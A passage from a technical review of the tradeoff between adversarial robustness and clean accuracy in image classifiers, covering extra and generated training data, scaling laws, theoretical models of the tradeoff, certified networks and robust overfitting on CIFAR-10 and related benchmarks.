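With true labels and about eight times as much data, the clean accuracy lost to robust training falls from 1.9 points to 0.7. With pseudo-labels the tradeoff disappears, but this overstates the benefit of the extra data. Both networks learn from the same pseudo-labels, 1.6% of which are wrong, and these errors hold back standard training more than robust training. Using true labels instead raises clean accuracy by 1.1 points for standard training and only 0.4 points for robust training.

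The SVHN result supports the limited-data explanation better than the CIFAR-10 result does, because the extra images come from the same dataset and have true labels. However, it covers only half the perturbation budget. At 8/255, Carmon and colleagues got weak and inconsistent results from adversarial training on SVHN. The extra images are also easier than those in the core set.

### Choosing the images

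Few of the 79 million Tiny Images show anything from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the choice of images matters a lot. Carmon and colleagues first trained a network to recognise the ten classes plus an eleventh for everything else. They then removed near-duplicates of the CIFAR-10 test images from the collection, applied the network to the rest, and kept the 50,000 images it assigned most confidently to each of the ten classes. They estimate that 90–95% of these images are relevant, although many of those labelled as frogs or deer show something else.

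Uesato and colleagues also took images from this collection, but got a very different result with 500,000 of them. They kept images whose search keywords matched the CIFAR-10 classes and ranked them by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. With 200,000 images, their method reached 85.9% clean accuracy, compared with 84.9% for TRADES without extra data. With 500,000, clean accuracy fell to 78.3%, and robust accuracy also fell. They attribute the drop to the larger share of images from outside the CIFAR-10 distribution. The network they used for ranking had no "none of these" class, which probably made it worse at excluding such images. Their training loss also differed from that of Carmon and colleagues, so image selection may not explain the whole difference between the two results.

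Carmon and colleagues tested how much the relevance of the images matters by replacing part of their selection with random Tiny Images. Completely random images barely helped adversarial training but did no harm. Robust accuracy clearly improved when half of the images were relevant, and with about 80% relevant the results were close to those of the full selection.

Even a good selection is not a random sample from the CIFAR-10 distribution. The network that selected the images was trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, so the "unlabelled" images carry some label information. Choosing the images it classified most confidently also favours typical ones, whose pseudo-labels are likely to be correct. This tends to leave out difficult images near the boundary between two classes, which might improve clean accuracy more. The 4.6-point loss that remains on CIFAR-10 is therefore not a reliable estimate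 of what would remain with 550,000 ordinary, correctly labelled images.

More images from the same source would probably not have settled the question. Carmon and colleagues found that 100,000 images gave about half the benefit of 500,000, although they did not tune the training for each amount. They also note that Tiny Images contains few relevant images beyond the 500,000 they chose.

In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that Tiny Images contained racist and misogynistic labels and offensive pictures. Its creators withdrew it and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Researchers can therefore no longer properly repeat the selection with different criteria, and many have since turned to generated images for additional training data.

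## Generated images and scaling laws

A generative model can supply unlimited training images, so it allows a larger test of the limited-data explanation than the 500,000 images from Tiny Images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained such a model on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used its output instead of the web images for robust self-training.

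Their best generator was a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer diffusion model and told it which class to draw, so every image came with a label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, combined images from three generators and trained a larger network on more of them. All three groups used the TRADES loss and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their best CIFAR-10 results are:

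| Work | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier record without extra data | 267 million | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 267 million | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 267 million | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 366 million | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, also uses. AutoAttack usually finds more errors than the twenty-step attack used for the earlier figures.

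### The remaining loss of clean accuracy

WRN-28-10, the network in the earlier comparisons, shows most clearly how far the tradeoff has shrunk. Wang and colleagues trained it with 20 million generated images to 92.4% clean and 67.3% robust accuracy. Standard self-training with the 500,000 web images gave 96.4% clean accuracy, so the gap in clean accuracy is now about 4.0 points, down from 6.7 when TRADES used the web images. The robust network still makes about twice as many errors on clean images as the standard one. A standard network trained on the same generated images would be a fairer reference, though Gowal and colleagues note that many believe such images do little for standard training.

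In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a vision transformer with 50 million generated images. It reached 95.1% clean and 72.0% robust accuracy, the highest clean accuracy at a comparable level of robustness. The best standard model in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of about 99.6%, roughly 4.5 points higher, but the two models also differ in architecture and training data.

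The loss of clean accuracy is larger on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, even though the usual perturbation budget there is only 4/255. Huang and colleagues reached 76.3% clean and 56.4% robust accuracy with ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network. The standard version, trained on ImageNet alone, has a reported clean accuracy of about 84%. The robust network had the advantage of starting from weights pretrained on a much larger collection, so the 7.5-point difference probably understates the loss.

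### What generated images add

A generator trained on 50,000 images draws only on those images, random noise and the assumptions built into its design, so its output contains no new information about the true distribution. Generating 100 million images therefore does not raise the number of examples, n, in the theorems to 100 million. If the generated images improve a classifier, then robust training on the original images had not extracted all the useful information in them.

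Huang and colleagues provide further evidence for this. They trained a robust classifier without any additional images, generated or otherwise, but encouraged its internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose from 55.3% to 57.7% and clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%. The gain in clean accuracy is more than half of what generated images usually recover.

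Even very poor generated images can help a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled a million extremely blurry images. Mixing these with real images raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. Their theoretical explanation is that a network with enough capacity needs only correct labels and some coverage of the realistic images, while a smaller network needs the generated distribution to match the true one.

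What the generator itself has seen makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Each time, they added a million generated images:

- With a generator trained on TinyImageNet alone, clean accuracy was 53.6% and robust accuracy 23.4%, about two points above the results without generated images.
- With a generator trained on the whole of ImageNet, clean accuracy was 65.2% and robust accuracy 31.3%.

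The second generator added information from real photographs outside the smaller training set. The two runs also used different proportions of real and generated images, but this difference is unlikely to explain a gain of more than eleven points in clean accuracy.

### Changing one factor at a time

The record results came from increasing the number of images, parameters and computation together, so they can't show which of these reduced the loss. Wang and colleagues also ran experiments that nearly isolate each factor. The table gives training length in passes of 50,000 images, real or generated.

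| Factor changed | Change | Held fixed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | none to 1 million | WRN-28-10, 400 passes | 84.6% to 91.1% | 54.4% to 63.4% |
| Images | 1 million to 50 million | WRN-28-10, 400 passes | 91.1% to 91.2% | 63.4% to 64.5% |
| Parameters | 36 million to 267 million | 1 million images, 400 passes | 91.1% to 92.0% | 63.4% to 65.5% |
| Training length | 400 to 2,400 passes | WRN-28-10, 20 million images | 91.3% to 92.6% | 63.7% to 67.3% |
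| Image quality | 5 to 20 generation steps | WRN-28-10, 1 million images | 88.9% to 91.1% | 57.8% to 63.4% |

The first million generated images produced nearly all of the gain in clean accuracy, and the next 49 million added about 0.1 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this plateau to the network's limited capacity. Both a larger network and longer training raised clean accuracy beyond the plateau, so it does not reflect an unavoidable conflict in the data.

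More computation helps only when there are enough images. Without generated images, doubling the training length from 400 to 800 passes lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points and robust accuracy by 1.4 points, even when Wang and colleagues kept the most robust checkpoint. The larger network in the table also needs more computation per pass, so that row does not completely separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more computation.

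The way generated images are labelled affects clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. Training on images generated without a specified class and then labelled by a classifier gave 89.8% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy. Generating images for a given class instead raised these to 91.1% and 63.4%. This agrees with Uesato and colleagues' finding that label errors mainly reduce clean accuracy.

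The tradeoff remains when the number of images is fixed. With a million generated images, lowering the TRADES penalty weight from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 91.1% to 92.5% and reduced robust accuracy from 63.4% to 62.3%.

### A formula for robust loss

To predict what happens beyond the sizes anyone has trained, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. They used seven generator settings to vary image quality, with Fréchet inception distances (FID) from 1.65 to 35.54. FID compares statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of a standard network, and a lower value means a closer match.

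With p parameters, n images and an FID of F, their main formula for the test loss is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{p^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{n^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

The first term falls as the network grows, and the second falls as the training set grows. The third is a floor that enlarging the network or the training set cannot reduce. Poorer images raise this floor and leave less room for additional images to help. Progress is slow because the exponents are small, and doubling p or n reduces the corresponding term by only about 15%.

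Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted the formula without the quality terms to 40 runs on images from their best generator, then fitted the two exponents for image quality to runs with three other generator settings. The complete formula predicted the loss well for two settings left out of the fit.

The computation needed for training is proportional to p times n. For a given amount of computation, the loss is lowest when the first two terms are almost equal, because their exponents are almost equal. The best network size grows as the 0.48th power of the computation, and the best number of images as the 0.52nd. With a hundred times more computation, the best network has about nine times as many parameters and is trained on about eleven times as many images. When the images are poor, the balance shifts towards parameters, because further images lower the loss less.

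By this formula, Wang and colleagues' best network was too large for its training set. For that network, the first term is about 0.06 and the second about 0.11. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the prediction by training a network of 79 million parameters, less than a third of the size, on more images with the same total compute. Robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 93.1%, so the better balance between network size and data did not reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

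The formula describes the combined TRADES loss, so it does not predict clean accuracy separately. Each network was trained on nearly every image only once, so data and computation rise together in these runs. The fit leaves out small networks trained on large sets of good images because they did worse than the formula predicts. Their results suggest that the benefit of more data depends on network size, whereas the formula adds the effects of data and network size.

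### The predicted ceiling near 90%

With unlimited parameters, unlimited images and an FID of zero, the predicted loss falls to the constant 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to trained networks, and this loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. At the FID of their best generator, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 84%. They estimate that even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

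The height of the ceiling is uncertain. It lies 16 points above the most robust network they trained, and a second formula that also fits their runs has a floor of 0.52, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 87%. An FID of zero is also not quite the same as unlimited real data, because Wang and colleagues computed FID against the original training images, so a generator that merely copied those images would score almost perfectly. In a mild case of this problem, one of Gowal and colleagues' generators had a better FID than the diffusion model (2.57 against 3.15), but its images showed slight signs of memorisation and training on them gave a lower robust accuracy (58.2% against 60.7%).

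### Attacked images that no longer show their class

To find out why a ceiling might exist, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the research group and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and reported their confidence. The three people later classified the unaltered versions.

On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, about 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. If they also classified correctly the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

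Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters recognised the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. This made 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class, for example because a picture of a horse had become a picture of a dog. The rest no longer showed any clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and the estimated human accuracy is 96.5%.

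The close match between 90.5% and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks. The raters were few and belonged to the group that built the network. They also misclassified roughly one in ten of the unaltered versions of the images, so the attack did not cause all their errors. The number of invalid images also depends on the network under attack, because attacks on more robust networks tend to fool people more often. The example images are more convincing than the percentages, since many clearly show another class.

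These images contradict the assumption that every perturbation within 8/255 is consistent. Without that assumption, a single predictor may not minimise both standard and robust error, and the usual robust error on CIFAR-10 cannot reach zero with any amount of data. Bhagoji and colleagues found that real images of different classes lie far apart, but an altered image of a horse can look like a dog even if no real photograph of a dog is nearby.

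A classifier can handle an inconsistent perturbation without losing clean accuracy if it labels the unaltered image a horse and the altered one a dog, as people do. Clean accuracy would suffer if training used the label "horse" for both, because the altered image would then be mislabelled. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training attack that turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but they did not measure how often this happens. Smaller budgets leave less room for such changes, which may be one reason robust self-training showed no loss at 1/255 and 2/255.

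### Networks with guaranteed robustness

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness to attacks that were not used in training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) studies networks whose robustness can be proven. These networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so changing the input by some ℓ2 distance changes the output by at most that distance. The paper allows perturbations up to a small ℓ2 budget of 36/255. If the score of the correct class exceeds every other score by more than √2 times this budget, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition.

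Prach and Lampert varied the amount of data while holding computation fixed, by training proportionally longer on smaller subsets of CIFAR-10. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about five points. Increasing only the training time gave much smaller gains, which soon levelled off.

Prach and Lampert then added up to a million of Wang and colleagues' generated images. For networks of fixed size, the gains continued at first but eventually faded. These networks had enough capacity for the original dataset, since they could fit its training images almost perfectly with a certified margin. A shortage of parameters therefore appears only as the data grow, which fits the law of robustness, under which a smooth exact fit requires on the order of nd parameters. But they did not test larger networks on the same images, and they suggest that the lower quality of generated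 images may be partly responsible for the fading gains. Randomised smoothing kept improving with more images in these experiments.

Clean accuracy falls sharply in these networks. With one architecture and dataset, changing only the loss function lowered clean accuracy from 93.2% to 76.8% and raised certified accuracy from 0% to 61.7%. The architecture can therefore reach high clean accuracy, but not at the same time as high certified accuracy.

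Prach and Lampert also constructed a problem in which a shortage of data could cause such a loss. In the version for 50,000 training examples, each input has 22 coordinates equal to +1 or −1, plus one tiny coordinate whose sign is the label. The label is also an arbitrary function of the 22 large coordinates. A linear classifier that uses the tiny coordinate is always right on clean inputs, but an attacker can set that coordinate to zero. A robust classifier must therefore learn the arbitrary function, which assigns a label to each of about 4.2 million combinations of the large coordinates. The training set covers only about 1% of these combinations, so no learner averages more than 51% robust accuracy. A learner that ignores the tiny coordinate also has to guess on almost all clean inputs, though it would lose no clean accuracy if the training set covered every combination.

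CIFAR-10 has a similar but milder property. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving 2% of the variance. A standard network still classified 85% of test images correctly, but certified accuracy was only 9%. Much of the information that helps a standard classifier is therefore too faint for a robust one to use.

### Data and size in pretrained vision models

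Outside adversarial training, model size appears to matter more for robustness than the amount of data. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 pretrained vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks, which included colour shifts, geometric masks, added objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style, had no access to the model and no limit on how much they could change an image. The study measured the share of correctly classified images that the models misclassified after an attack.

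Considered separately, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point lower success rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a 13.4-point lower rate. However, larger models usually have larger training sets (the correlation is 0.59). A joint fit that accounts for this reduces the differences to 0.5 points for data and 12.5 points for parameters.

These figures describe differences between existing models, which also vary in architecture, training method and data quality, so comparisons within a family of models are more informative. The four DINOv2 models were trained on the same 142 million carefully selected images, and the larger ones were more robust. Among CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, a larger training set almost always improved robustness for a given architecture. Data therefore probably matters more than the joint fit suggests.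 Because the attacks are neither worst-case nor limited to a small budget, the study offers little evidence on whether the same factors would reduce the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

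## Models in which more data does not remove the tradeoff

Training on generated images has reduced the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about four points, and whether more data would remove the rest is an open question. In several simple models it would not, because even a learner that knows the data distribution exactly has to give up clean accuracy to become robust. In some of these models, the drop grows as the training set gets larger.

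### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Here p is the reliability of x₁, not the number of parameters. Each of the other d features is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, and the average then gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. This budget is too small to change the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

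Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can have the best of both. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p = 0.95, the factor in front of δ is 19. A classifier with 96% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19%.

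The proof compares attacked examples with unaltered examples of the opposite class, because their weak features have the same distribution. Without an attack, the weak features always come from the distribution of the true class, and x₁ disagrees with them in a share 1 − p of cases. With the attack they always come from that of the wrong class, so x₁ disagrees with them in a share p of cases. Suppose the classifier follows x₁ in a fraction a of the cases where the two disagree, and contradicts both in a fraction b of the cases where they agree. Then

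$$\text{standard error}=(1-p)\,a+p\,b,\qquad \text{accuracy under attack}=p\,a+(1-p)\,b.$$

Every correct answer under attack thus has a matching error on unaltered inputs. The ratio of robust accuracy to standard error is highest when x₁ and the weak features disagree, where it equals p/(1 − p), so robust accuracy can be at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error. A classifier that followed x₁ for a random fifth of inputs and the weak features for the rest would come close to this limit, with about 99% standard and 19% robust accuracy.

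This argument does not depend on the size of the training set or the complexity of the classifier. The proof covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the result as one about linear classifiers. Nakkiran's suggestion that the model class is too simple therefore cannot explain the loss here.

Tsipras and colleagues also show that adversarial training finds the robust solution when the learner knows the distribution. When the weak features are slightly stronger, a standard linear support vector machine has more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained version ignores the weak features, so its standard and robust accuracy both equal p. With p = 0.95, it loses at least four percentage points of standard accuracy even though training worked as intended.

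The attack in this model makes the wrong class more probable than the correct one given the features, so the best standard classifier changes its prediction. This means the attack is not a consistent perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues exclude such attacks by assumption, which is why their models have no tradeoff in the infinite-data limit.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell the digits 5 and 7 apart on MNIST. Standard training used even pixels that were barely correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training ignored all pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the most informative pixels also gave a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. But they point out that a finite training set also produces weak correlations by chance. Some of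 the ignored pixels may have been noise, which more data would reveal.

### Features with different amounts of noise

The same conflict arises between ordinary Gaussian features when some are much noisier than others. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* analyses classes with means μ and −μ and covariance Σ under an ℓ2 attack. The best standard classifier has the weights Σ⁻¹μ, which favour features with little noise. The best robust classifier has the weights

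$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where τ increases with the budget. Adding τ to every variance makes little difference to a noisy feature but greatly reduces the weight of a quiet one.

For example, suppose one feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2. Without an attack, they are equally informative. With an attack budget of 1, the best standard classifier has a standard error of 0.2% and a robust error of 78%. The best robust classifier relies mostly on the first feature and has a standard error of 1.5% and a robust error of 14%. Both classifiers are computed from the known distribution.

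The paper proves that an adversarially trained linear transformer converges to the robust solution, so it has excess standard error even with unlimited data. This excess occurs only if the informative directions have at least two different variances. If all the variances are equal, the standard and robust weight vectors both point along μ and the excess disappears.

The paper also reports experiments with six-layer transformers on real images, in which adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% on Tiny ImageNet and from 78.0% to 74.6% on Caltech-256. The drop on Caltech-256 is about as large as the variation between runs. Both experiments used limited data, so the theorem may not explain these drops.

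### How more examples can increase the clean loss

Min and colleagues studied what happens on the way to the infinite-data limit. In their main model, the classes are Gaussian with means μ and −μ, and the classifier is linear with no weight larger than W in absolute value. The loss is −y(w·x), so a lower, more negative value is better. An ℓ∞ attack adds ε‖w‖₁ to this loss, so adversarial training maximises

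$$\sum_j\big(w_j u_j-\varepsilon|w_j|\big),$$

where u is the average of the training inputs after multiplying each by its label. The learner can solve this separately for each coordinate. A weight with the same sign as u_j contributes |w_j|(|u_j| − ε), which gives a simple thresholding rule:

$$w_j=\begin{cases}W\,\mathrm{sign}(u_j) & \text{if } |u_j|>\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } |u_j|<\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

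The formula printed in the paper, W·sign(u_j − ε·sign(u_j)), is wrong when |u_j| is below ε. In that case it gives the coordinate a weight of size W with the wrong sign, although a weight of zero has a lower robust loss. The figures below use the corrected formula.

In one dimension, with mean 1, standard deviation 2 and W = 1, the average u is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 2/√n. The expected clean loss is the probability that u is below −ε minus the probability that it is above ε. The table also shows the gap between the robust and standard classifiers, calculated before rounding.

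| Examples n | Standard training | Robust, ε = 0.9 | Robust, ε = 1.2 | Gap, ε = 0.9 | Gap, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.32 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 4 | −0.68 | −0.51 | −0.41 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 16 | −0.95 | −0.58 | −0.34 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.69 | −0.16 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| 400 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

At ε = 1.2, the clean loss is lowest with four examples and then rises towards zero. With one example, u exceeds 1.2 by chance 46% of the time, and the classifier then uses a feature that helps on unaltered inputs. With 400 examples, u is almost always close to its true value of 1, which is below the budget, so the classifier drops the feature. This is the right decision under attack, and the expected robust loss falls from 0.39 with one example to 0.005 with 400. More data increases the clean loss because the learner can tell more reliably that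 the feature is not robust.

Min and colleagues describe a medium regime between weak attacks and strong ones such as ε = 1.2. In this regime, where the budget is just below the mean, the clean loss falls, rises and falls again as n grows. The regime disappears under the corrected rule, because the clean loss then falls steadily for every budget below the mean. However, simulations that do not use the formula still show a rise at such budgets. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, the ordinary classification error rose and then fell for budgets between 0.7 and 1.0. For a support vector machine in two dimensions, with a mean of 1 in each, the error already increased with n at a budget of 0.7.

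In the published version, Min and colleagues say they include the strong regime mainly for completeness, because attacks in practice usually do not exceed the signal. But an attack can be weak for one feature and strong for another. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a budget of 0.06 is negligible next to x₁ but twice the mean of each weak feature. The thresholding rule treats each coordinate separately, so with unlimited data it keeps the features whose means exceed ε and drops the others.

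Min and colleagues also prove a result for clean classification error in their Manhattan model. The inputs lie in N columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The learner chooses the height of the boundary in each column and leaves it at zero where it has no data, which classifies both points correctly. To protect a positive training point against perturbations of size ε, it must lower the boundary to μ − ε. If ε exceeds 2μ, the boundary ends up below the negative point in the same column, and the classifier gets that point wrong. The clean error is therefore half the share of columns that contain training examples, and on average it rises with every new example. If ε is below 2μ, the clean error is always zero.

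### When the gap itself widens

Chen and colleagues analysed the difference in clean loss between robust and standard classifiers trained on the same data. For the Gaussian model with means μ_j and standard deviations σ_j, they prove the following:

- If the budget exceeds every mean, the gap widens with every additional example and never closes.
- If the budget is below every non-zero mean, the gap first widens and later narrows to zero. It is certain to widen as long as

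$$n<\min_j\ \max\left\{\tfrac32,\ 2\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu_j}\right\}\left(\frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right)^2.$$

Their proof uses the same incorrect formula, but correcting it halves the gap without changing these conditions. For ε = 0.9 in the table, the condition guarantees that the gap widens up to 18 examples, and the exact peak is at about 24. The gap can keep widening for arbitrarily many examples when the budget is just below the mean or the noise is large. Someone who stopped an experiment during this stage would wrongly conclude that more data cannot close the gap.

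In their one-dimensional regression experiments with Gaussian inputs, the gap widened at every budget they tried, even 0.05. With whole-number inputs averaging 6, the gap narrowed for budgets up to 6 and widened for budgets of 7 or more.

But a wider gap in this loss does not necessarily mean a larger drop in accuracy. The linear loss keeps falling as the score grows, even after the classifier's answer is correct. In the earlier Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates, σ = 4 and ε = 0.5, the theorem guarantees that the gap widens up to 23 training examples. Yet with only two, both classifiers typically misclassify fewer than one unaltered input in ten billion. These theorems are therefore weaker evidence about clean accuracy than the limit proved by Tsipras and colleagues or the Manhattan model, which both concern classification error. They are also consistent with the shrinking gap on CIFAR-10,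 which could belong to the later stage, when the gap narrows.

### Human vision and the distance between classes

The usual objection to these models is that people recognise images correctly after changes they can hardly see, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. A geometric version of the objection is that if every possible image of one class is more than 2ε from every possible image of any other, a classifier could assign each input to the class with the nearest possible image and make no errors, with or without an attack. This is because an attacked image would be at most ε from its own class and more than ε from any other.

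Bhagoji and colleagues found that sampled photographs of different classes lie far apart in ℓ∞ distance, but distances between samples can be misleading in high dimensions. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with the settings used above, the closest pair of opposite-class inputs in a sample of 50,000 would typically be about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the attack budget. Even so, no classifier with 99% standard accuracy can exceed 19% robust accuracy. The noise makes any two samples differ greatly in at least one coordinate, but the attacker only has to make an input look typical of the other class, not turn it into another sample.

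Even if the classes are separate, a learner has to find the robust classifier from a finite sample. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that this can take more examples by a factor of d. Separation would therefore support the limited-data explanation, because the loss of clean accuracy would be avoidable in principle.

Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks may depend on brittle features even on a benchmark where a perfect and robust classifier exists. Robust training would then reduce accuracy by removing those features. This is plausible, but it concerns what current networks learn rather than what the distribution allows, so better training or more data might still remove the drop in accuracy. The argument from human performance is also weaker at the usual budget of 8/255, since people misclassified some of the attacked images in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues.

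### How far a small attack moves the boundary

For a fixed distribution, the conflict between robustness and accuracy becomes small as the perturbation budget ε shrinks. Morris and colleagues show that the robust boundary moves by at most order √ε in general, and order ε for a smooth boundary. They assume that one class becomes clearly more likely than the other away from the boundary. If the optimal robust region for one class extended too far into the other, cutting a ball out of it would lower the robust error, which contradicts its optimality.

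An earlier bound by two of the three researchers was of order ε^(1/(d+2)). At CIFAR-10's dimension and a budget of ε = 8/255, this expression is 0.999, so the bound places almost no constraint on the boundary. The new bound is of order √ε, which is 0.18 at the same budget, although both bounds also contain unknown constants.

The result also limits the loss of clean accuracy. The two classes are almost equally likely near the best standard boundary, so moving the boundary slightly adds little standard error. Under the paper's assumptions, the difference in the classes' densities grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, so moving the boundary by a distance h raises standard error by order h². Within any bounded region, the loss is at most of order ε in general and of order ε² for a smooth boundary.

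A rate in ε for a fixed distribution does not rule out a large loss of accuracy at a small attack budget in high dimensions, because the constants depend on the distribution and typically grow with the dimension. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker needs a budget of only 6/√d when η = 3/√d. This budget shrinks to zero as d grows, but the classifier that uses only x₁ still has about five percentage points less clean accuracy than the best standard classifier.

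### Hard examples and robust accuracy

On real images, additional examples can also lower robust accuracy while improving clean accuracy. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then removed either the hardest or the easiest 10,000 of the 50,000 images from adversarial training:

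| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.7% | 53.4% |

Including the hardest images raises clean accuracy by 2.5 points and lowers robust accuracy by 1.6, so more examples do not always improve robustness. This result does not show that more examples reduce clean accuracy.

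Lee and colleagues explain the result with a variant of the model of Tsipras and colleagues in which hard examples lack the robust feature. These examples contain only weak features and a "memorisation feature", which looks robust during training but is not robust on new data. These assumptions build in much of the conclusion, though other experiments support them. Standard training on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.6% clean accuracy, almost the same as the 78.5% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images reached only 19.9% clean and 8.7% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% and 39.6% on the easiest. The hard images on their own are therefore useful for standard training but provide almost no robustness.

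The benefit of removing hard images shrank once more than about 20% of the training set was removed, and it was smaller at lower budgets. The experiment removed images chosen for their difficulty, so it does not predict the effect of a larger random sample. It is more relevant to the 500,000 web images used by Carmon and colleagues, whose shortage of hard images probably favoured robust accuracy over clean accuracy.

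The damage from hard images appeared late in training. When Lee and colleagues lowered the learning rate after 100 passes through the data, the network began to fit the hard images under attack, and its robust accuracy on test images began to fall.

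## Fitting the training data exactly and robust overfitting

The late fall in robust accuracy that Lee and colleagues linked to hard images is an example of robust overfitting, in which robust error on test images starts to rise during adversarial training while robust error on training images keeps falling. Rice and colleagues found this on four image datasets in 2020. A theory published a year later explains how it can happen even when the data contain no noise. According to the theory, part of the loss in robust accuracy comes from fitting scarce data exactly, which a learner can avoid without collecting more data.

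### Learning curves under attack

Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, dropped by a factor of ten after 100 passes and again after 150. Robust test error was lowest shortly after the first learning-rate drop and then rose by 8.2 points. In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling or levels off, so practitioners tend to train for as long as they can.

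The table gives their results for ℓ∞ attacks. CIFAR-100 is a companion dataset to CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Budget | Robust error, most robust checkpoint | Robust error, end | Standard error, most robust checkpoint | Standard error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
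| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train a published network, and they fluctuate widely. On the other three datasets, standard error fell slightly while robust error rose. Robust overfitting therefore cannot explain why adversarial training raises standard error on CIFAR-10. At the most robust checkpoint, before the overfitting, standard error was already 13.9%, compared with about 5% for standard training.

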